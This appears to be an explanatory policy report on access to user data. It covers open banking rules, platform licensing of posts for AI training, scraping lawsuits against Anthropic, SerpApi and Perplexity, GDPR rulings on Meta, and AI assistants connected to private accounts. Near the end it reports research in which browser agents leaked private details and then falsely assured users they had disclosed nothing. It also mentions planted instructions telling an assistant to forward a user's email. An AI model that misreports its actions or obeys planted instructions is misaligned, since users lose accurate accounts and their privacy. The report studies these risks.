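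Banking groups sued on the day the bureau announced the final rule. Under the Trump administration, the bureau told the court that its own rule was unlawful, and the financial technology industry joined the case to defend it (Harris, 2026). In July 2025, news broke that JPMorgan Chase planned to charge financial technology companies for customers' data. This angered several of the president's allies, including one of his sons, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Tells Judge It Plans to Redo Consumer Data Rights Rule* (2025). By the end of the month, the bureau had changed course again and said it would write a new rule. In August, more than 80 industry leaders asked President Trump to prevent the fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Presses to Rewrite Open Banking Rule*.

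On 29 October 2025 Danny Reeves, a federal judge in Kentucky, stopped the bureau from enforcing the 2024 rule while it reconsidered. He thought the rule probably exceeded the bureau's powers, set unreasonable deadlines and banned fees without clear authority from Congress, according to FindKnowDo's *Court Pauses CFPB's "Open Banking" Rule Pending Reconsideration*. The first banks would otherwise have had to comply by 30 June 2026.

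The bureau sent its revised proposal for White House review in the summer of 2026, and the text was still secret in August, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). Such reviews normally take up to 90 days, after which the bureau can publish the proposal and invite comments. It would then have to write a final version, which banks or their competitors could challenge again. The bureau has reportedly considered letting banks charge for requests beyond a certain free number. Banks argue that secure APIs are expensive to run and that the law does not forbid them to recover the cost. But a fee can also restrict access, as Twitter's prices did for researchers, and a bank may compete with the companies it charges.

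Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) describes a market that runs largely on private contracts. Banks negotiate access with individual companies or with aggregators such as Plaid, which connect many apps to many banks. These contracts can cover audits, insurance and liability, which gives customers some protection, but that protection depends on each bank's bargaining power and willingness to enforce the terms. Password-based scraping is still common. A bill in Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would require aggregators to explain the risks of scraping and let customers opt out. It would also forbid banks to block scraping for customers who don't opt out.

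Some states may act first. Two matching bills in New York would give residents and small businesses a right to share their financial data without fees, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Consumer Finance Monitor suggests that state attorneys general might try to enforce the 2024 federal rule, since the injunction binds only the CFPB. That could be difficult. The bureau's *Personal financial data rights* page says the court suspended the compliance dates, which would leave banks with no deadline to meet.

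### How far the model fits social media

Access to bank data is easier to license partly because the data concerns fewer people besides the customer. Priya's statement shows who pays her salary and perhaps a friend who repaid her for dinner, and neither agreed to share this with her budgeting app. But it doesn't include the friend's page likes, as Kogan's files did. A licence for Kogan's quiz would have helped to identify him and restrict what he did with the data, but it would not have given him the consent of the quiz takers' friends.

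Bank data is also not public, so a scraper needs the customer's password or a flaw in the bank's security. Clearview, by contrast, could build its database from pages that anyone could open. Licensing the users of Facebook's API would do nothing about companies that never use it, and requiring insurance and a regulator's approval for every shop with a Facebook login button would be absurd. A more realistic scheme would license only companies that want sensitive data, such as private messages, or data about very large numbers of people. That would be stricter than the yearly certificates Facebook must now collect from developers, because the regulator would decide who gets access.

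The largest difference between open banking and social media may be that a bank can count stolen money and refund it. Having to pay the refund gives the bank a strong reason to watch for fraud. A social network loses no definite sum when a developer sells someone's political views, and German courts took years to put even a rough price on a leaked phone number. Leaked bank data can also cause harm that is hard to price. A statement may show payments to a fertility clinic, a trade union or a divorce lawyer, and if a budgeting company leaked it to the customer's employer, the refund rule would not help the customer.

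## Training AI on users' posts at Reddit, X and Meta

Social media platforms usually decide which AI companies may train on their users' posts, unlike in open banking, where customers decide which licensed companies may read their accounts. Reddit sells AI companies permission to train on its users' posts, X largely reserves posts for training its own models, and Meta trains its own models on Facebook and Instagram posts.

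A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, when it gets a word wrong. Forum posts are good training material because people ask questions, disagree and correct each other in ordinary language, and the votes show which answers readers liked. For years developers collected this material without paying for it. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2, its 2019 model, from web pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had voted up.

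### What the 2023 prices were for

In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users of its API. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told The New York Times that Reddit's data was valuable and that the company didn't need to give it to some of the world's largest companies for free. From July Reddit charged 24 cents per 1,000 requests, with a free allowance for small users.

The first people to suffer were the developers and users of third-party apps, not AI developers. Apollo, a popular iPhone app for reading Reddit, made about 7 billion requests a month, which would have cost its developer roughly $20 million a year. It closed on 30 June, after thousands of Reddit's forums had shut temporarily in protest.

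Reddit's API terms forbid developers, including those who pay for requests, to train models on posts without permission from the rights holders. A company that wants to train on Reddit posts therefore needs a separate licence, which Reddit can refuse however much the company offers.

Twitter, now X, ended free access to its API in 2023. Elon Musk first blamed scammers and bots for abusing it. In April he also accused Microsoft of illegally training on Twitter data, and in July he blamed scraping when he limited how many posts each account could read in a day. X's terms now ban scraping without written consent. Since June 2025, its developer agreement has also banned using posts to train or fine-tune a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model).

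The ban did not cover X itself, which changed its privacy policy in 2023 so that it could train AI on users' posts. In March 2025, Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, bought X. Musk's complaints about bots may well have been sincere, but the restrictions also denied xAI's competitors a steady supply of new conversations.

Platforms sold data licences before there was demand for AI training data. Twitter earned about $572 million from data licensing and other services in 2021, its last full year as a public company, much of it from firms that track news and opinion. X no longer publishes such figures. Reddit told investors in February 2024 that it had signed data licences worth a total of $203 million over two to three years. It made a deal with Google that month, and techyes cites a Bloomberg report of a licence worth about $60 million a year with an unnamed company. Reddit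 has more than 100 million daily users, so that licence would bring in less than 60 cents a year per user.

Reddit still earns far more from advertising than from licensing posts. According to Particle.news' *Reddit Pushes Low-Capex AI Strategy After Q3 Beat*, ads made up $549 million of Reddit's $585 million revenue in the third quarter of 2025, so licences can have supplied at most about 6%. But licences cost Reddit very little to provide, and they are worth less if buyers can get the same posts from a scraper.

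### What a licence does for the person who wrote the post

Suppose a woman described her postnatal depression in a Reddit forum in 2019. Reddit did not ask her before it licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI in 2024. She had accepted a user agreement that lets Reddit pass her posts on to other companies. She kept the copyright but gets no share of the fee. If she objects to a licence, she can do little except delete the post.

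Shopifreaks' *Reddit’s DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026) reports that Reddit's contracts require licensees to delete posts when users remove them. How much this helps the user depends on what the licensee has done with the post.

Some AI products search a stored collection of posts each time someone asks a question and write an answer from what they find. If a platform's AI partner removes a user's deleted post from that collection, the product can no longer find it. The partner can also leave the post out of the training data for its next model. But if a model has already trained on the post, that training slightly changed billions of weights, along with millions of other posts, and left no separate file to delete. Erasing the original does not reverse those changes. The company would have to retrain the model without the post or use newer methods of approximate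 removal, which are hard to verify. US regulators have ordered companies to destroy models built on unlawfully obtained data, but a user who deletes a post has no comparable power.

The remaining risk for a single post is usually small, since models seldom repeat word for word something they saw once. It is larger for text that many sites have copied. She may also object to a company building a product from what she wrote to other new mothers, even if no model ever repeats it.

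The best argument that licensing protects users is that unlicensed scrapers aren't notified when a user deletes a post, as licensed partners are. This argument is hard to test because the contracts are confidential and outsiders can't see whether partners delete anything. In March 2024 Reddit disclosed that the FTC was looking into its sale of users' posts for AI training. Lawsuits may now reveal more than that inquiry has.

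### Three lawsuits over scraped posts

Reddit and Google have sued companies that took posts or search results without paying.

| Suit | Legal theory | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit against Anthropic, June 2025 | Breach of Reddit's user agreement and four related claims under California law | In a state court, which heard Anthropic's request to throw out the claims in August 2026 |
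| Reddit against SerpApi, Perplexity and others, October 2025 | Bypassing a technical barrier that protects copyrighted work, plus claims under New York law | Most of the case against SerpApi and Perplexity survived in July 2026 |
| Google against SerpApi, December 2025 | Bypassing the same barrier | Dismissed in July 2026 and again in November, when Google had until 30 November to amend |

None of them is an ordinary copyright claim. Users, not Reddit, own the copyright in most posts, so Reddit could not easily sue over the copying itself. AI companies also have a good defence to copyright claims in fair use, an exception to copyright. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, found that training Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, on copyrighted books was fair use, although the authors' claims over pirated copies went ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted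 Books to Train AI Models* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Meta have also argued that training on unlicensed work is lawful and necessary for AI. But fair use is a defence to a copyright claim, and a company accused of breaking a contract can't rely on it.

### Reddit against Anthropic

Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots copied its posts to train Claude and visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped them. Anthropic moved the case to a federal court in July 2025, arguing that Reddit's state-law claims were in substance copyright claims. If so, federal copyright law would override them. Intellectual property lawyer Vivek Jayaram thought Reddit was avoiding copyright claims because they are "harder to prove", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*.

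X had already lost a similar argument in May 2024, when Judge Alsup dismissed its suit against the scraping company Bright Data. He did so partly because he thought X was using contract and state law to create a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users.

In March 2026 another federal judge, Trina Thompson, accepted Reddit's argument and returned its case to the state court. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) explains what she thought took each claim beyond copyright:

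- **Breach of contract:** Reddit's user agreement restricts how visitors may reach the site and bans conduct that harms its servers.
- **Trespass and unjust enrichment:** Reddit says Anthropic got around technical safeguards.
- **Interference with contracts:** Reddit has promised its users to protect their privacy, and says Anthropic bypassed measures that served this purpose.
- **Unfair competition:** Reddit says Anthropic publicly promised to respect robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone, and then ignored it.

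Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that when Thompson wrote that she "finds" Anthropic bound by the user agreement, she was deciding only where the case belonged, based on Reddit's own allegations. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with her that the agreement allows bots onto the site but prohibits scraping. He also called Reddit's contract theory "an allegation of a bargain".

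Anthropic raised the copyright argument again in San Francisco, where the two sides spent nearly two hours on it before Judge Harold Kahn on 12 August (Daily Journal, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, 2026). Miller (2026) wrote in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's point about privacy but did not indicate how he would rule.

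### Reaching Reddit through Google

Someone who can't scrape Reddit can scrape Google's search results instead, since these include extracts from Reddit posts. SerpApi, a company of about 42 people in Texas, sells a tool that does this. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) lists Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and the AI search company Perplexity among SerpApi's customers.

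Google uses a system called SearchGuard to try to stop automated searches. When a search comes from an unfamiliar source, Google sends the visitor's browser a small program. An ordinary browser runs it and returns the required information without the person noticing, while most automated software fails and gets no results. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) alleges that the scraping companies SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy disguised their software as human users. Reddit says they opened almost three billion pages of results containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025.

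Reddit also set a trap for Perplexity by publishing a test post that only Google's search engine could read. Reddit says that Perplexity's answers contained the text within hours. The CanaryTrap experiment used planted email addresses in a similar way.

Reddit's main claims rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. Congress had measures such as DVD encryption in mind. Sookman (2025) describes a December 2025 ruling in which a New York judge decided that a crawler does not violate this part of the law by ignoring robots.txt, because robots.txt is only a request to stay out and doesn't block bots.

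On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York let most of Reddit's case proceed. SerpApi had argued that SearchGuard could not control access to text anyone could read. Engelmayer disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that opens a house to its residents but not to other visitors, as Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains. In the hiQ case, by contrast, judges thought that the anti-hacking law probably didn't apply to pages anyone could open. A platform may now be able to make its pages public and still have a legal claim against someone who uses a machine to bypass access controls.

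Perplexity said that it had only bought scraped data, and that the law does not forbid this. It also called the steps connecting it to any wrongdoing a "daisy chain", according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). Engelmayer thought Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity did more than buy data, because Perplexity had set the terms of the searches and run them itself.

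He dismissed one DMCA claim, about tools that defeat limits on copying, because SearchGuard controls who gets in, not what they do with the text afterwards. He also dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims as copyright claims in disguise. Four months earlier, Thompson had reached the opposite result on two California claims with the same names. The laws and the facts differ somewhat, but scrapers in the United States still can't be sure which rules apply to them.

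The July ruling decided only whether Reddit's allegations could support a claim, so Reddit still has to prove them. The parties were still arguing in the autumn, when Perplexity gave up on hiring the law firm Proskauer Rose because the firm had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

### Why Google's suit went worse

Google made almost the same argument about its own barrier and lost. It said in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* that it respects websites' crawling instructions, while SerpApi overrides them and resells content that Google has licensed.

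Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi on 20 July. She ended the case permanently for the many search results that contain nothing copyright protects, according to PPC Land. Other results include licensed pictures in a Knowledge Panel, the box of facts that Google shows beside some results. Google's claim over these failed because the law covers a barrier only if the copyright owner has authorised it, and Google had not set out the terms of its licences. She let Google try again on that part. She also rejected some of SerpApi's arguments, including that only a copyright owner can sue, according to Search Engine Journal.

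Reddit did better eleven days later because it had described its contracts in more detail. It said its licences restrict what partners may do with posts and require them to guard against unauthorised access. This made it plausible that Google ran SearchGuard partly on Reddit's behalf.

Google responded in August with a new complaint that relied on three confidential licences, one of them with Reddit. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Amends Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Licensed Content* (2026) quotes Google's allegation that Reddit had told it "not to enable third parties to extract and independently commercialize the licensed content". PPC Land observes that SerpApi may get to see the licences because the complaint relies on them. SerpApi replied that Google had dropped its earlier theories about Google Shopping and Google Maps and was left with a much narrower case.

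On 9 November Gonzalez Rogers dismissed that version too. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that she did not declare scraping lawful. She wanted more detail about the licences, the copyrights and the content, and the case would end permanently if Google missed the deadline. Schwartz adds that Google seems to be blocking many scrapers by technical means.

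### Whose interest the courts are protecting

Most of these legal theories protect the platform, not its users. If Reddit wins damages for breach of contract, the money goes to Reddit. In its New York lawsuit, Reddit says it lost profits because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence. Even if Reddit wins, a user who doesn't want any AI company to use her post isn't protected, because Reddit would be willing to license it to Perplexity at the right price.

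In a SerpApi press release (2026), the company's founder, Julien Khaleghy, complains that Reddit wants to make money from posts that millions of people gave it for free. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and SerpApi doesn't pay those people either. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt and has no such stake, objects that Reddit is suing over posts that users hold the copyright to and that the defendants took from Google. He also thinks that fees aimed at AI companies shut out everyone else. He had already called the suit a threat to the open web in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025).

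Two of Reddit's arguments do concern users. In California, it says that Anthropic interfered with its promises to protect their privacy. In New York, Engelmayer gave weight to the deletion feature because he thought it lets people talk candidly about subjects such as addiction, fertility and mental health. Someone who regrets a post about her drinking can remove it from Reddit and, through the licences, from Google, but not from a scraper's database. That is a loss to her, and Reddit is better placed than she is to sue a scraper.

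Still, Reddit decides whether to make the argument. Users can't force it to sue or stop it from settling for a licence fee with weaker deletion terms. If Reddit itself failed to pass on deletions, neither suit would give users a remedy.

### European regulators and first-party training

Meta can train on Facebook posts without a licence or a scraper, so access restrictions cannot limit this training. Data protection law can limit it in Europe, because the GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data.

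In May 2024 Meta told European users that it would start training AI on their public posts on 26 June. Meta relied on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not require consent. A company using this basis must show that its purpose is lawful, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that people's own interests do not outweigh the company's. Users could object by filling in a form. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, arguing that Meta should have to ask for consent first. Meta paused the plan on 14 June after a request from the DPC, the Irish regulator.

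The DPC moved even faster against X, which had begun training Grok on Europeans' public posts in spring 2024. That August, the regulator asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order. Within days, X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and it made the promise permanent in September, about a month after the DPC went to court. X could still train on later posts, and the DPC opened a new inquiry into Grok in April 2025.

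The DPC also wanted a common European position on Meta's legal argument. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that AI developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interests, depending on factors such as the safeguards and how people could reasonably expect their data to be used. It added that regulators can order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model.

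Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with training AI on adults' public posts and comments and on what people typed to its chatbot, Meta AI, but not on private messages between friends. Training started on 27 May.

The DPC did not try to stop Meta's training. Six days before it started, the DPC issued a statement listing what Meta had changed since the pause: clearer notices, a longer notice period, an easier objection form, and measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the models' output. It told Meta to report that October on how well these changes worked. The statement did not rule that the training was lawful. The year's delay had improved the terms for users but had not given them what noyb wanted.

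Meta's users in many countries have no right to object to AI training on their posts. In September 2024 a Meta executive confirmed to an Australian Senate inquiry that the company had used adults' public posts going back to 2007, and that Australians could not opt out. Meta said it offered the choice in Europe because of the law there.

### The Cologne ruling

A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's AI training before it began. The court refused on 23 May 2025. After the quick review such cases allow, it found that Meta had a legitimate interest in building AI and no equally effective way to do so with less data. Users had known of the plan since 2024 and could object or make their posts private. The posts were already public, and Meta was removing names, email addresses and similar details before training.

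Sensitive data raised a harder question, because the GDPR generally forbids companies to use information about someone's health, religion, politics or sex life without explicit consent or another specific exception. One exception covers information that people have made public themselves, and the court thought it applied to users who write publicly about, for example, their own depression. It does not cover a post about someone else's depression, since that person did not publish the information and may not have a Facebook account. The court reasoned that the ban protects such a person only once they ask Meta to remove the information, much as a search engine has to deal with sensitive pages when someone complains about them.

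This is a practical answer, since nobody can check billions of posts by hand for mentions of other people's illnesses. But it helps Ben only if he knows that Ann wrote about him and that Meta is training on her post. Like the old friends permission, training on posts lets one person's choice expose another. The exposure is different, though, because Kogan received a file with each friend's name on it, while Meta does not give anyone such a file and a model trained on Ann's post would probably never mention Ben.

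The Cologne court was deciding only whether to issue an urgent order, so a full trial could still reach a different result. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig rejected a similar request from a Dutch foundation because the foundation had waited too long for the matter to be urgent, so that decision did not change the Cologne court's answer to the main legal question.

### The case for training on public posts

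Meta argues that its models should understand Europeans, so they need to learn from how Europeans write, including dialects, local references and jokes. It also points out that Google and OpenAI had already trained on data from European users. If a company could use only the posts of people who had opted in, it would get a small and unusual sample, and its AI would probably serve everyone else less well.

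There is also a reasonable case that training on users' posts is proportionate. One person's holiday posts have almost no effect on a model, and using them does little to that person's privacy if the company filters out names and contact details. Many people get something useful in return. If every developer had to buy licences, only the richest could afford them, while platforms would need none for their own users' posts.

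People who wrote on Facebook in 2009 could not have expected their posts to train a chatbot. A right to object helps only those who know about it, and few people read the notices that explain it. Objecting before 27 May 2025 could keep a person's posts out of the training, but objecting a year later can affect only future models. Meta could have met part of this criticism by training only on posts written after it announced the plan, but it chose to include older posts too.

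### Chats that choose advertisements

On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that it would use conversations with Meta AI to personalise posts and advertisements, and the change took effect on 16 December. More than a billion people use Meta AI each month, and people tell chatbots things that they would not post. Someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots.

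Users could adjust their advertising settings, but they could avoid this use of their chats only by not chatting. Meta said it would not choose advertisements based on conversations about subjects such as religion, sexual orientation, politics, health or ethnic origin. People outside the company cannot easily check how it classifies a conversation, such as whether a question about wheelchair ramps counts as health or home improvement.

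No third party receives the conversation, so the restrictions that platforms have placed on developers since 2018 do not apply. Meta left the EU, the UK and South Korea out of the launch, which suggests that stricter data protection laws affected the decision, but it did not rule out extending the feature later.

In the United States, a coalition of privacy and consumer groups asked the FTC that October to block Meta's plan. The FTC's 2020 order gives it little basis for doing so, because the order bans few uses of data outright and Meta announced this use more than two months in advance. The limits on minors' data that the FTC proposed in 2023 would ban advertising based on teenagers' chats, but they are still not in force.

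### The EU's proposed changes for AI

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package it presented as simplifying the EU's digital rules. One new article would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems, unless another law requires consent or a person's interests outweigh the company's. Companies would have to minimise the data, explain what they were doing and give everyone an unconditional right to object. This would strengthen users' position, because at present a company can in principle refuse an objection if it has compelling reasons.

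Another change would cover sensitive information such as Ben's depression. Companies could train on data that still contained some of this information, provided they had tried to avoid collecting it. If they found any, they would have to remove it or, if that would take disproportionate effort, keep it from appearing in the AI's answers. Unlike in Cologne, the duty would not depend on Ben making a request. But the company would initially decide how much effort was disproportionate, and removing something from a trained model nearly always takes a lot of effort.

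The Commission also proposed a narrower definition of personal data, under which the same records could be personal data for a company that could identify people from them but not for one that couldn't. This could matter more than the provisions on AI, because the GDPR doesn't apply to data outside the definition. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition. They were less worried about legitimate interests, which the Board had already accepted as a possible legal basis for training AI.

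The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments both agree to it, and they can change any of these provisions first. For now, the existing GDPR governs Meta's training in Europe. One German court declined to stop the training in an urgent ruling, and the regulator has chosen to monitor it.

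## AI assistants connected to users' accounts

In this section, an AI assistant is a system built on a language model that reads a user's accounts or acts in them on the user's behalf. It can read private email, calendars, files and workplace chats, usually because the user asked it to, whereas the posts that Meta trains on in Europe are public. People have good reasons to connect an assistant. For example, one that can search ten years of email may find the guarantee for a broken boiler in seconds. But much of a mailbox consists of messages from other people, most of whom have never heard of the company that makes the assistant.

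### Connectors and browser agents

An assistant can reach a user's account through a connector. The assistant's maker uses an access token to request data through the platform's API, as the photo album company did. The platform knows which company is making the request, and can limit how much data that company takes or cut off its access.

Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to other software. A developer writes a program called an MCP server, which gives the model a list of tools, such as one for searching messages. When the model calls a tool, the server runs it and returns the result.

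A browser agent instead uses websites much as a person would. It works in a browser where the user has already logged in, so it needs no token. Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has such an agent. The agent takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site, as Rijo explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). Its requests come from the user's own computer, and the website may not be able to detect that software is making them.

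Connectors, in principle, give an assistant narrower access than browser agents have. Permission to read a user's calendar does not let the assistant read their email, while a browser agent can open any page its user can, and a screenshot captures whatever is on the screen. According to *PrivWeb* (2025), agents that read a page's underlying code can also pick up personal data that the page never displays.

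In practice, many connectors have broad permissions too. *OAuthHub* (2026) analysed 62 apps from Google's marketplace, including Zotero, a citation manager. Zotero requests permission to see, edit, create and delete all of a user's Google Drive files, although it only works on citations in particular documents. *OAuthHub* suggests that Google's permissions are not specific enough. But some developers may have asked for more access than they needed, since Google offers a permission limited to the files a user opens with an app.

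### One mailbox, four hundred correspondents

Suppose Dana's Gmail mailbox holds messages from 400 people, including her sister, her doctor and her builder. She connects an AI assistant to it and asks the assistant to list the jobs her builder still has to finish and add them to her to-do app. The assistant's server searches the mailbox for the builder's name, and Gmail returns nine messages. The server sends these messages and Dana's request to a language model, which may run on another company's computers. The model writes the list and passes it to the to-do app through a connected tool.

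| Company | What it can receive | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's maker | Everything the token covers, typically all messages and attachments, even if it fetches only nine. Also Dana's questions and the answers | Dana, on Google's permission screen |
| The model provider, if it is a different company | Whatever the maker includes in each request: here, the question and the nine messages | Dana, by accepting the maker's terms |
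| The to-do app | Whatever the model sends it: ideally a list of jobs, but possibly the builder's phone number or whole messages | Dana, when she connected the app, and perhaps again before the tool ran |

None of the 400 correspondents agreed to this. Facebook's old friends permission also exposed people without their agreement, and in similar numbers. Kogan's quiz exposed about 290 people for each person who installed it. An email to a friend usually reveals more than a list of page likes. But the correspondents chose to write to Dana, who could always have forwarded their messages or read them aloud to someone.

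The more important difference is the purpose. Dana opens one mailbox for a task she has stated and gets the result herself, whereas Kogan collected friends' data for a political consultancy. If Dana's assistant fetches nine messages and deletes its copies afterward, her doctor and her sister are no worse off. But some assistants might copy the whole mailbox to answer faster next time. The maker would then hold a copy of what 400 people wrote, and with a million customers like Dana, its collection would be far richer than Kogan's. Dana might see the same permission screen whether the assistant deletes the nine messages or keeps the whole mailbox.

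### What assistants and their tools collect

*Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular AI assistants that people install as browser extensions. The researchers tested each one on 20 websites, half of them private, such as a mailbox, a health portal and a bank account. They asked the assistant to summarise the page, followed up with a question and recorded what left the browser. Nine of the ten sent their requests through the maker's own servers. Several sent complete email threads, or enough of a patient's records to answer questions about their entire medical history. Merlin also copied what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a tax refund page.

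The assistants need a page's text to summarise it, so it isn't surprising that they sent the page. None of the ten tracked scrolling or clicks unrelated to the extension. Merlin's and Harpa's practices are harder to excuse. Merlin sent users' questions to Google Analytics, which isn't necessary for a summary. Harpa collected health records, grades and private messages, although its Chrome store page said that it did not collect user data.

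Two of the ten audited assistants worked with less access. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address to its server, which then tried to open the page itself, so it could not read anything behind a login. Wiseone asked for consent on each new site. All ten products may have changed since the audit.

Agents can also reveal information through the links they click, without sending it directly. For example, an agent that learns from a members' page that its user is a union official might then open another site's help page for union officials instead of the general one, which would reveal the user's role to that site. *AgentTell* (2026) tested browser agents that read something private on one site and then did a task on another, after the user had told them not to disclose it. In one test, agents that had read the user's affiliation chose the matching route through the second site in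 90.3% of sessions. Nobody had tricked the agents, and the task did not require the disclosure. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message wrongly assured the user that it had disclosed no personal information.

*SPILLage* (2026), a study of oversharing on live websites, summarises related findings. Ukani and colleagues showed in 2025 that the software used to run agents may switch off or misconfigure browser protections such as tracker blocking. Other researchers found that models can answer questions about privacy correctly and still fail to protect it when they act. Separate research covers attackers who plant instructions where an agent will read them. For example, a stranger could email Dana instructions for her assistant to forward her messages.

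Connected tools are difficult to survey because there are so many. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a search for tools that put advertising into their results, counted more than 330,000 remote MCP servers in November 2026. Developers can label a tool read-only, but the label is optional and an assistant cannot rely on it.

Smaller studies have examined the code itself. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) examined 10,655 MCP servers and found 1,317, or 12.4%, in which private data could end up in a log, a visible output or a message to another computer. Such a flaw puts data at risk but doesn't prove that any leaked. An earlier study, *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025), found that 1,438 of 2,562 plugins used network functions. Many tools need these functions to work, but the plugins typically ran on the user's own machine with little isolation from everything else on it.

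OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, raises similar problems. Of 500 GPTs sampled in *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025), 109 relied on other companies' services. According to *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025), OpenAI did not regulate what data such services collected, and users typically learned of this collection only if they looked for it.

An app can protect its user by asking for approval before the model runs a tool. Majeed and Mahmoud (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 apps on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that only 37.2% asked for approval. Many projects there are experiments, so the figure may be higher for widely used assistants. Approval also protects users less when requests are frequent, because they soon stop reading them.

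### Permissions that people forget

Users were not keeping track of connected apps even before these assistants existed. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 432 Google users, then had 214 of them install an extension that read the list of apps connected to their accounts. Two thirds had at least one app with access to their data, not counting services they had only signed in to with Google. Of the 214, 79% said they rarely or never reviewed their apps. After looking at the list, 95% wanted a reminder at least once a year.

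Participants were more concerned about apps seeing basic personal information, such as an email address, than about apps reading their email, calendars or files, even though the second kind of access is riskier. The study suggests that they trusted Google to have vetted the apps. They were younger than the general population and may have overstated how careful they were, so the true share who never check could be higher.

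Balash and colleagues proposed that Google revoke an app's access after a period of disuse, much as Facebook does. This would help less with an AI assistant, because someone may use it daily to draft letters but not ask it about their email for months. The mailbox permission would need its own expiry date, based on when the assistant last used it at the user's request.

### Slack's limits on copying messages

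Slack, a workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, tightened its rules for outside apps in May 2025. *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) limits commercial apps sold outside Slack's own marketplace to one request a minute and 15 messages per request. Apps that customers build for internal use may still make at least 50 requests a minute, each returning up to 1,000 messages. At these rates, an internal app could copy a million messages in 20 minutes, while an unreviewed commercial app would need 46 days. The new limit does not apply to existing installations or to marketplace apps, which Slack reviews free of charge.

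Slack changed its terms at the same time. They now ban bulk exports, lasting copies or indexes, and the use of the data in large language models, according to the National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). The ban on language models can't cover every use, because Slack's new API lets an app search for relevant messages and give them to a model as context without storing them on its own servers, as Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* explains. A revision that October added wording on temporary caching and on storage required by law (Slack, 2025).

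Slack mainly argues that copies of messages undermine its access controls. If a company removes an employee from a private channel, Slack stops showing him the channel's messages, but an index that another company built before the removal might still return them. An app that searches Slack only when someone asks a question avoids this problem. It also exposes fewer people's data.

The same rules help Salesforce's business. Many customers had relied on outside tools that copied and indexed their messages. These tools must now run their searches through Slack, on Slack's terms, while Salesforce, which sells its own AI assistants, keeps the whole archive. Slack's supplemental terms also let Salesforce use customers' data for training in connection with search. A customer's consent is no longer enough to let a competitor index its messages. Slack could have left that choice to customers and required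 strict security instead, so the ban on lasting copies looks more commercially motivated than the limit on unreviewed apps.

### Google's rules for apps that read Gmail

Google treats permission to read Gmail messages as one of its most sensitive, and a developer must pass Google's review to get it. A developer whose servers store or transmit the messages must normally also pass regular security assessments by an outside firm. Google's policy lets developers use the messages only for features that are prominent in the app. It bans using them for advertising or to train general-purpose AI models, and it allows the developer's staff to read them only in narrow cases.

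These rules would protect Dana's correspondents fairly well if every developer obeyed them, because they still apply after the data reaches the developer's servers. But they are terms of a contract with Google, and the correspondents can't enforce them. An assessor who checks whether hackers could break in may not find out whether the developer has trained a model on the messages.

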